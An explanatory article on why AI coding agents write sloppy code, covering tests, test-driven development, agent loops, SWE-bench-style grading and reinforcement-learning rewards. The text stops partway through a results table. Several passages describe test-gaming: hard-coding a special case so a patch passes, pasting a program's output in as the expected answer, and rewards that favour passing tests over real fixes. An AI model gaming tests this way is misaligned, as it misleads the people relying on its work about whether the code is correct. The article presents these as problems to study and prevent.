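# Training and testing language models to write less sloppy code

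## Tests, coding agents and the two proposed remedies

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write a large share of new software. Programmers commonly check software with tests, small programs that feed it an input and compare the result with a known answer. Code can pass all its tests and still be sloppy: needlessly long, duplicated, tangled, inconsistent with the rest of the project, or written without care for cases that no test covers. Researchers and companies are trying two remedies. One is to train models on the quality of their code as well as its test results. The other is to use tests to guide a model while it writes and to check the finished code.

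A small example shows the problem. Suppose an online shop charges 5 for delivery and waives the charge on orders of 50 or more. A programmer could write that rule in the language Python like this:

```python
def total(prices):
    goods = sum(prices)
    delivery = 0 if goods >= 50 else 5
    return goods + delivery
```

Or like this:

```python
def total(prices):
    goods = 0
    if prices is not None and len(prices) > 0:
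        for i in range(len(prices)):
            current_price = prices[i]
            goods = goods + current_price
    if goods > 50:
        delivery = 0
        final_total = goods + delivery
        return final_total
    else:
        delivery = 5
        final_total = goods + delivery
        return final_total
```

The shop has three tests. Each one runs the function on a list of prices and reports a failure if the total is wrong:

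```python
assert total([20]) == 25
assert total([30, 40]) == 70
assert total([10, 10, 10]) == 35
```

Both versions pass all three tests. The long version adds up the prices in a loop instead of using Python's built-in `sum`, checks for an empty list that the loop would have handled anyway, and ends with the same two lines written twice. It also uses `>` where the rule needs `>=`, so a customer who orders goods for exactly 50 pays 55. The tests miss this bug because none of them tries an order of exactly 50.

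### What makes code sloppy

The long version is poorly structured and has an error in an untested case. One more test, `total([50]) == 50`, would expose the error. No test of this kind will expose the duplicated lines, because it checks only the program's output, which the duplication doesn't change. Finding the duplication requires reading the code, which a colleague, a second language model or a static analyzer can do. A static analyzer is a program that inspects code without running it and reports likely defects, complexity or breaches of style.

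Programmers care about structure because they expect to change the code later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-search program built around text patterns. It works well until someone asks for searches that follow the grammar of the programming language, which requires replacing the whole design. Tests of the program's current behaviour don't reveal this problem. The paper also describes a typical sloppy fragment, which the long version of `total` resembles. It has hand-built loops where a standard function exists, needless checks for empty lists, and names for values that the code uses once. Low-quality code in high volume is nicknamed "slop".

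Software buyers may want more than good structure and correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, distinguishes four qualities: correctness, readability and maintainability (taken together), efficiency, and security. Sloppy code mostly falls short on the first two, though a case carelessly left untested can easily be a security hole too.

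Tidy code isn't necessarily correct, either. The short version of `total` charges 5 for an empty basket. That could be a mistake, depending on what the shop wants, and the stated rule doesn't settle the question.

### Kinds of test, and where the right answer comes from

A project's tests together form its test suite. A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself, as the three tests above do. An integration test runs several pieces together. For the shop, it might place an order through the website's code and check that the payment system receives the right sum. The broadest integration tests are called end-to-end or system tests. According to Google's *Larger Testing*, they typically involve several real dependencies, such as databases, where narrower tests use stand-ins. Unit tests are faster, so a programmer can run them every few minutes, and a failure usually points close to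 the fault.

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The term describes the test's purpose, so a test of any size can be a regression test. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics*, an outline of the standard guide to the profession, lists unit and integration testing under the target of a test and regression testing under its objectives. Some organisations keep a very large number of regression tests. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an essay by a former employee of the processor designer Centaur, reports that when a test there found a bug, engineers generally kept the test forever after fixing the bug. The full collection eventually took three months to run on the company's machines, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before submitting a change.

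Each of these tests needs an expected answer, the result it treats as correct. In the shop's first test the expected answer is 25, which somebody had to work out from the delivery rule. The technical term for a source of expected answers is "test oracle", and an older edition of the SWEBOK guide uses "oracle problem" for the task of deciding whether a result is acceptable. The guide mentions two methods, having a person inspect the results or comparing them with those of a trusted existing system. Both methods may be unavailable for the empty basket, in which case someone has to ask the shop.

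A test can also specify the expected answer only partly, for example by requiring that the total never falls below the price of the goods. This is easy to check on thousands of random baskets without working out any totals by hand, but the long version of `total` would pass, since 55 is more than 50.

Test coverage is the share of a program that a test suite runs. The shop's three tests achieve 100% line coverage on both versions. Branch coverage is stricter because it requires the tests to take each decision in the program both ways. The tests don't do this on the long version because none of them supplies an empty list. Adding a test that does would bring branch coverage to 100%, but the customer with an order of exactly 50 would still pay 55. Tests can therefore achieve high coverage without checking the code properly. *SWEBOK Problems, Part 2*, a critique of a draft of the guide, cites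 the guide's warning against treating coverage as the objective of testing, and adds that almost any kind of test can achieve it.

### Test-driven development

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test before the code that makes it pass. *Canon TDD*, a newsletter post by Kent Beck, who popularised the method, sets out the steps. The programmer lists the situations that the new behaviour must handle, turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, and changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass. The programmer may then refactor, which means improving the design of the code without changing what it does, before returning to the list for the next item.

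This cycle is usually called red, green, refactor, after the colours that testing tools give to failing and passing tests. For the long version of `total`, the programmer first writes the test `total([50]) == 50` and watches it fail (red), because the function returns 55. Google Cloud's *How test-driven development amplifies AI success* explains that this failure is a sign that the test works and that the behaviour is still missing. Changing `>` to `>=` makes the test pass (green). With four passing tests, the programmer can now refactor the function, cutting it down to the three lines of the short version, and run the tests again to check that it still behaves the same way.

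So TDD addresses both errors and untidy code, but it enforces only the correction of errors, through the tests. Beck's own list marks tidying as optional.

Beck also lists mistakes people make with TDD, several of which recur when models write the tests. Some people write tests that check nothing, just to raise coverage, or delete the check from a failing test so that it appears to pass. A subtler mistake is to run the program and paste its output in as the expected answer. On the long version of `total` this would yield the test `total([50]) == 55`, which passes, looks like the others, and would fail if someone later fixed the bug. Beck objects that pasting defeats the double checking that gives TDD much of its value. When a person independently works out 50 from the delivery rule, the mismatch with the program's 55 exposes the mistake.

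### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it signals that the task is done. The program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, runs the commands.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

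Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a rival product, describes how the agent might fix a project's failing tests. It might run the test suite, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the suite again. The agent uses the error messages to work out where to look, and the final run to determine whether it can stop. If the suite contains no order of exactly 50, the agent gets no signal that anything is left to do.

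The prompt must fit within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can get lost this way. For example, a request to keep the code short and follow the project's conventions might disappear halfway through a long task. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session.

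### How researchers grade work on a real project

Three tests are enough to grade one function, but most programming consists of changes to large existing projects. For that work, researchers grade a patch, the set of changes that a programmer or agent submits. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual format. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, built from the history of real projects.

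Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposals to add a patch to a project, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept those that the projects' maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. A test that failed before the fix and passed after it is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether a patch solves the reported problem. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, a regression test meant to catch patches that break something else. They dropped every candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test, as well as those whose tests call a function that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks. The median task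 has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Once it has produced a patch, the grading program restores the original project, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) states that a half-finished fix, a complete fix that breaks one old behaviour and a patch that fails to apply all count equally as failures. Benchmarks for other programming languages have adopted the same rule, including the Java track of Multi-SWE-bench, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) uses.

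In this format, the shop's bug report would be a complaint from a customer who spent exactly 50 and paid for delivery. The fail-to-pass test would be `total([50]) == 50`, and the three old tests would be the pass-to-pass tests. An agent could solve the task by adding one character. It could also leave the faulty comparison and insert a special case above it, `if goods == 50: return 50`. Both patches pass all four tests and get the same grade, although a maintainer would probably ask for changes to the second.

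The pass-to-pass tests cover less of a project than their number suggests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis of a 500-task subset vetted by human annotators, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that the grading uses only those of the project's test files that the human fix touched. A patch can therefore pass and still break something elsewhere in the program.

### Two remedies that act at different times

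A language model's output depends on the text in its prompt and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During inference, when someone uses a finished model, the weights stay fixed and only the text changes. An agent that runs a test, reads the failure and corrects its code therefore learns nothing lasting. It could make the same mistake in a new session if the project's files contain no note or test about it.

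The proposal to train on quality would change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that receive a higher reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. With the shop's three tests, the short and long versions of `total` would both receive 1, so training would not favour either. The proposal would add a measure of the code's quality to the reward, such as a static analyzer's count of problems or a grade from another model that follows a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. If that works, the model writes better code on every later task without anyone asking it to. But only those who hold a model's weights and can pay for the training can try it.

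The proposal to guide and check an agent's work with tests applies to one task at a time, and anyone who uses an agent can adopt it today. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three arrangements. A person can write the tests and leave the code to the agent, or the agent can write a failing test and wait for a person to approve it. The agent can also go through the whole cycle alone, which the article calls by far the most common arrangement at present. The arrangements differ mainly in who confirms that the expected answers are correct. None of them changes the model, but the tests can stay in the project as regression tests and constrain later changes by agents or people.

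Kadam sorts techniques for improving code in a similar way, by whether they act before the model writes, while it writes, in a loop afterwards, or in training. The timing affects how much harm a bad test can do. A test with a wrong expected answer can spoil a patch in one project, but in training it rewards the wrong behaviour, which the model may then repeat in unrelated projects.

Some ideas combine the two remedies. A test suite that guides an agent at work can also supply the reward in training, if someone packages the project as an environment, which is a runnable copy with a task and a way to grade it. Training can also target the skill of testing. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* raises the possibility of building and selling environments that teach models to write better tests. This would change the model's weights, but the benefit would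 come when the trained model checks a piece of work.

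## How sloppy code is measured and how common it is

Researchers measure sloppiness in three main ways. They compute a score from the code itself, ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept a patch, or grade the patch against a rubric. A few studies instead look at what happens when a person or an agent later has to build on the code.

### Scores computed from the code

Orlanski and colleagues, whose benchmark SlopCodeBench supplied the earlier example of a code-search program, compute two scores for each program. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The score combines this with the function's length:

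```text
mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Because of the square root, a function that is four times as long has only twice the mass, so complexity counts for more than length. Suppose the online shop's program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout` | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
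| `discount` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `receipt` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only `checkout` is above the threshold, so erosion is 120 / 152, or 0.79. Splitting `checkout` into functions of complexity 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to 0, even if the program were no easier to follow.

The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

```text
verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both / all lines
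```

A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, which Orlanski and colleagues drew from model-written code, best practice and complaints on social media. It counts as duplicated if it has the same structure as other code in the program.

Both versions of `total` have an erosion of 0, since even the long one is well below the threshold. Verbosity is more likely to differ between them, because its patterns cover things like hand-built loops and needless checks. Neither score depends on whether `>` should be `>=`.

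### Agents that extend their own programs

A program that an agent writes in one go has little time to degrade, so SlopCodeBench divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the program it has written so far, but no record of its earlier sessions. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests.

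In the code-search problem, the first checkpoint requires text searches in Python files. The second adds two programming languages, the third adds searches by grammatical structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because it includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. Counting only each checkpoint's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

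Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240. The model had replaced a call to Python's standard command-line parser with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. The human projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents. Only 18 of the 473 were more verbose than the average agent program, and a project's popularity made little difference. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but the median rise between sampled versions was about a fifth of the agents'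 average rise per checkpoint.

This comparison is rough because the human projects had often been through years of review, while the agents wrote new command-line programs that nobody reviewed. The amount of work between two sampled versions of a project also differs from the amount in a checkpoint. The difference in level is too large for these problems to explain, but the claim that agents degrade code about five times faster is less certain.

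The agents' instructions also matter. The standard prompt told them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. An "anti-slop" prompt listed the habits to avoid, with these results:

| Model | Erosion: standard | Erosion: anti-slop | Verbosity: standard | Verbosity: anti-slop | Checkpoints passed: standard | Checkpoints passed: anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
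| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to a third. That roughly matches the drop in verbosity, which was 28% to 36%, but erosion fell by 34% to 58%. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded on average than the human projects.

The anti-slop prompt lowered the share of checkpoints passed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5 lost more than a third of its passes. A second prompt, which made the agent write a plan first, improved quality less and reduced passes slightly more. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. The code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next in every case except GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. Much of the sloppiness in a first version therefore seems to come from not asking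 for better code, but asking does little to stop the code from getting worse at later checkpoints.

### Asking the maintainers

Scores like these don't show whether the people responsible for a project would mind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches written by agents. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the vetted subset of SWE-bench. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that human programmers had written and the same projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where each patch came from.

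The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close. METR used the 68% as a baseline to account for how strict and inconsistent such reviews are, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

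On that adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below their scores on the benchmark's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, after allowing for noise in their decisions.

Sloppiness accounts for only some of the rejections. Maintainers gave a main reason for each one: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are bugs that the tests missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than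 Anthropic's models.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and because better prompts might well fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The tasks were small, with human fixes of about 17 lines on average, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several releases old.

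### Grading against a rubric

Maintainers can't review hundreds of patches every time a company releases a model, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards once for its benchmark, FrontierCode. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build 150 tasks, each with its own rubric, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover whether a patch behaves correctly, keeps existing features working, passes the project's style checks, includes good tests, changes only what it needs to, and is readable. Programs check whatever they can, and a language model judges the rest.

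A criterion is a blocker if failing it would stop a maintainer from merging the patch, and a non-blocker otherwise. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including non-blockers such as style and readability. In a rubric for the shop's delivery bug, `total([50]) == 50` would surely be a blocker, and a rule against repeated lines might be a non-blocker. The long version of `total` would then score 0. If its comparison were corrected, it would pass but lose some points for the repetition.

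Quality criteria can also be blockers. One task in a C++ project requires the agent to route every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. For warnings that run to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest to standard error directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each such warning would go there. No test of the program's current output could catch this problem, which the rubric treats as a blocker. Some programmers would find that harsh, and the scores depend on how strict the maintainers chose to be.

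Lu and colleagues published the first scores in June 2026, for three nested sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three: 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks (Diamond), 34.3% on the 100 hardest (Main) and 51.8% on all 150 (Extended). On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on Diamond, 16% on Main and 37% on Extended.

These are average rubric scores that mix correctness with quality, so a score of 13.4% doesn't mean that 86.6% of the patches were sloppy. Many may not have worked.

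### Building on agent-written code

The main practical complaint about sloppy code is that it makes the next change harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took tasks from four benchmarks in the style of SWE-bench and emptied the functions that each task concerned, leaving only their names and parameters. An agent then rewrote the functions. This gave two versions of each project, one with the human-written functions and one with the agent's, and both passed the tests of existing behaviour. The agent then tried to resolve the benchmark's original issue on each version. The issue, tests and model were the same both times, so a consistent difference in success should come from who wrote the functions.

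Agents usually did worse on agent-written code. Across four models and four benchmarks, their success rate was lower in 12 of the 16 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. By task type, the average drop was largest for refactoring (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

Some of the individual figures are based on very few tasks. One benchmark had only 16 tasks common to all four models, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there represents two tasks, and Claude's gain of 6.2 points represents one. Patel and colleagues also ran each combination only once. The pooled result is more reliable. In 454 cases the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other, and in 64% of those it succeeded on the human-written version.

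Patel and colleagues compared the two versions' functions on cyclomatic complexity, length and two related measures, and none of these predicted which version would succeed. This casts some doubt on scores like erosion, which is based on cyclomatic complexity, although a two-step experiment on a handful of functions can't show what happens after erosion accumulates for years. An abstract of the same experiment under another title, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, reports that complexity and verbosity rose more with agent-written code. Both findings can be true if agents write more complex code but later tasks mostly fail for other reasons.

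Changes in how a function checks its input or handles errors did predict failure. For example, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with a default. Where the agent had changed such behaviour, the odds that only the human-written version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. A language model acting as judge traced the failed test to such a change in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the rest remain unexplained. Part of this may come from the set-up, since the tests belong to the human-written project and may expect its way of handling errors.

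Patel and colleagues didn't test how people fare with agent-written code, because they would have had to recruit many developers. They also didn't go beyond two steps. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* tests longer sequences with SWE-STEP, a framework of 168 tasks and 963 pull requests from six Python projects. Agents work through the pull requests in order, so their earlier mistakes stay in the code. Testing each task on a clean copy of the project overestimated the agents' performance by up to 20 percentage points. Even when their patches passed the tests, the agents added more complexity and technical debt (shortcuts that someone will have to fix later) than human developers did.

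### Sloppy code in real projects

Experiments leave out the people who review an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file. It then compared how each project changed after adoption with how similar projects without Cursor changed over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences.

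Adoption raised the number of static analyzer warnings by about 30% and code complexity by about 42%, after allowing for the size of the codebase. Duplication rose by 7%, which could be chance. Programmers added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained. He et al. also found that accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work, which would help explain why the gain didn't last.

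A configuration file doesn't show how much a team used Cursor, and some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favourable conclusion using data from roughly the same period. The study covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and 4,027 by people, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, projects had reverted (undone) 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code didn't differ detectably from the human rate. No agent's code needed more follow-up work per changed line than human code, and the agents' pull requests were less likely to contain patterns associated with security flaws (2.9% against 4.6%).

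The follow-up measure favors large changes because it divides the number of later commits to one file by the size of the whole change. Claude Code, whose median pull request changed 495 lines compared with 52 for people, did best on it. Users also choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the hard ones for themselves. Ninety days is also a short time for bad structure to cause problems.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kraishan followed individual changes that had passed review in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. He et al. measured whole codebases, typically from small projects, with a median of 51 stars and three contributors. Careful review could keep sloppy code out of the first group while it builds up in the second. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it.

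### Whether newer models are less sloppy

On SlopCodeBench, scores improved across recent OpenAI releases but worsened across Anthropic's. Erosion fell from 0.73 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, and verbosity fell from 0.50 to 0.32. Over a similar run of Anthropic releases, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48. METR's maintainers had ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on an earlier generation of models, so a company's lead on quality may not last long or may depend on who is measuring. Even GPT-5.5 with the standard prompt was well above the human averages for erosion and verbosity.

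Those results don't include the models of autumn 2026, but FrontierCode's do. Cognition has revised the benchmark twice since June, and the versions need to be kept apart. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a score of 0 to any run in which the agent looked up the solution on the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduces harder tasks and gives scores on both versions:

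| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Opus 5.5's 54.6% can't be reliably compared with Opus 4.8's June results, because the table doesn't show which set of tasks the 1.1 scores cover. The improvement would be 20.3 percentage points over Opus 4.8's 34.3% on Main, but only 2.8 points over its 51.8% on Extended.

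In version 2.0, 28 points separate the first and last models, up from 11. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Cognition also put more weight on what it calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a competent programmer would infer. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both. On this evidence, the best models now do a fair amount of what maintainers want, but the others fall well behind when the tasks are larger and the instructions leave more out.

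The newest models still have trouble building on their own work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine of them 69 long tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as taking an interpreter for the language Lua from version 5.1 to 5.5 one release at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were never completed by any model. It is unclear how much of this is due to sloppy code, because by design the grading does not cover the program's internal structure, apart from a few stated rules such as removing outdated functions. A tangled program that works can therefore get full credit.

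## Training on test results

Researchers and companies that train coding models by reinforcement learning usually base the reward on tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that the standard main reward, both for writing code and for resolving issues, comes from running the program. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open coding model, calls unit tests a reliable and scalable learning signal because a computer can run them to check correctness directly.

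### One round of training

The training program draws a batch of tasks, each with a description for the model and a set of hidden tests. The model makes several separate attempts at each task, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grading program runs the tests on every attempt and assigns a reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with an above-average reward for their task become more likely and the rest become less likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used batches of 64 issues from real projects with eight attempts at each, or 512 patches per batch.

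A widely used algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an attempt did than the others at the same task:

```text
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose that three of eight attempts pass all the tests and receive a reward of 1, while the other five receive 0:

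```text
mean                = 3/8                    =  0.375
standard deviation  = √(0.375 × 0.625)       =  0.484
advantage of a pass = (1 − 0.375) / 0.484    = +1.29
advantage of a fail = (0 − 0.375) / 0.484    = −0.77
```

A rare success counts for more. If only one attempt in eight passed, its advantage would be +2.65. Some systems use a simpler rule called leave-one-out, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing the result. In the example with three passes, it would give each pass +0.71 and each failure −0.43.

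Neither rule depends on how an attempt passed. If the passing attempts included the short and long versions of the shop's `total` function, both would get +1.29. GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore makes the long version's hand-built loop and duplicated lines more likely, along with the parts that made it pass.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. When all eight pass, this wastes a good opportunity to compare clean code with sloppy code, since every program works.

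### All tests or a share of them

With an all-or-nothing reward, a patch that fails one of fifty tests gets the same 0 as one that fails them all. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that text that isn't valid code also gets a 0. An alternative is to use the share of tests passed as the reward, which gives partly correct attempts some credit and leaves fewer groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

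In practice this has helped less than one might expect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models on programming puzzles with each kind of reward, keeping everything else the same. The final success rates were within 0.3 percentage points in three of four comparisons, and the share-based reward was 2.2 points worse in the fourth. When each model had 16 tries at a problem, the share-based reward was worse in all four. It sped up early training in one run, but the two versions of that model ended up solving almost the same training problems, with 97% agreement.

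An attempt can pass many tests without being close to a correct solution. One of the puzzles asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo a fixed number. One attempt multiplied everything into one enormous number and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. A reward based on the share of tests passed pushes the model towards the first attempt and away from the second, although the second needs only a small fix.

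Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed attempts at 392 such problems into fixable ones and dead ends. In 57.4% of the problems, the reward raised the probability of at least one dead end while lowering that of a fixable attempt. The figure depends on how the language model labeled the attempts, but this would explain why the extra feedback didn't help.

### How easy tests distort the share

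The problem gets worse in real projects, where most tests check old behaviour. On the median SWE-bench task, a patch that does nothing would fail the one test of the fix and pass the 51 regression tests, for a reward of 0.98. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks two old features would get 0.96. Neither patch is acceptable, but the second scores lower even though it is the only one that makes any progress.

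Xu and colleagues measured this effect on patches from their training runs. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the average penalty for losing working behaviour was 3.71 times the average reward for gaining some. Patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantage. The model trained with this reward collapsed. Its score on held-out issues stayed below its starting level, and they stopped the run early.

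Their remedy, CodeLift, recalculates how much each test counts for every group of attempts. It merges tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, since these probably check the same thing, and it merges patches that pass exactly the same tests. It then weights each group of tests by how many kinds of patch fail it:

```text
difficulty = kinds of patch that fail the test group / all kinds of patch
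weight     = difficulty / sum of all the difficulties
```

A test that every patch passes gets a weight of 0. A hundred tests that always pass or fail together count as one. As the model improves, tests that used to be hard lose weight, but regain it if some patches start to fail them again.

One of the training issues concerned pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The patch had to add deprecation warnings for three internal classes, remove those classes from a public list of names, and keep an existing function working. Two of the eight patches did as follows:

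| Tested behaviour | Tests | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 3 | 0.375 | pass | fail |
| List of names | 1 | 0.375 | fail | pass |
| Existing function | 1 | 0.25 | fail | pass |
| Everything else | 4 | 0 | pass | pass |
| **Share of tests passed** | | | **0.78** | **0.67** |
| **CodeLift reward** | | | **0.375** | **0.625** |

Patch A passes more tests only because the warning check is repeated for each class. Patch B gets two of the three behaviours right, and CodeLift ranks it higher.

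CodeLift also scores the agent's unfinished work. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the training program saves the code and later runs the hidden tests on it. On an issue in the numerical library NumPy, the agent made a repair that passed all eight hidden tests, then rewrote it so that five failed. Ordinary training would have penalised the whole attempt, but CodeLift gave the repair a positive advantage and the rewrite a negative one.

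Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several rewards and measured how often a single attempt resolved an issue:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0% | 12.2% |
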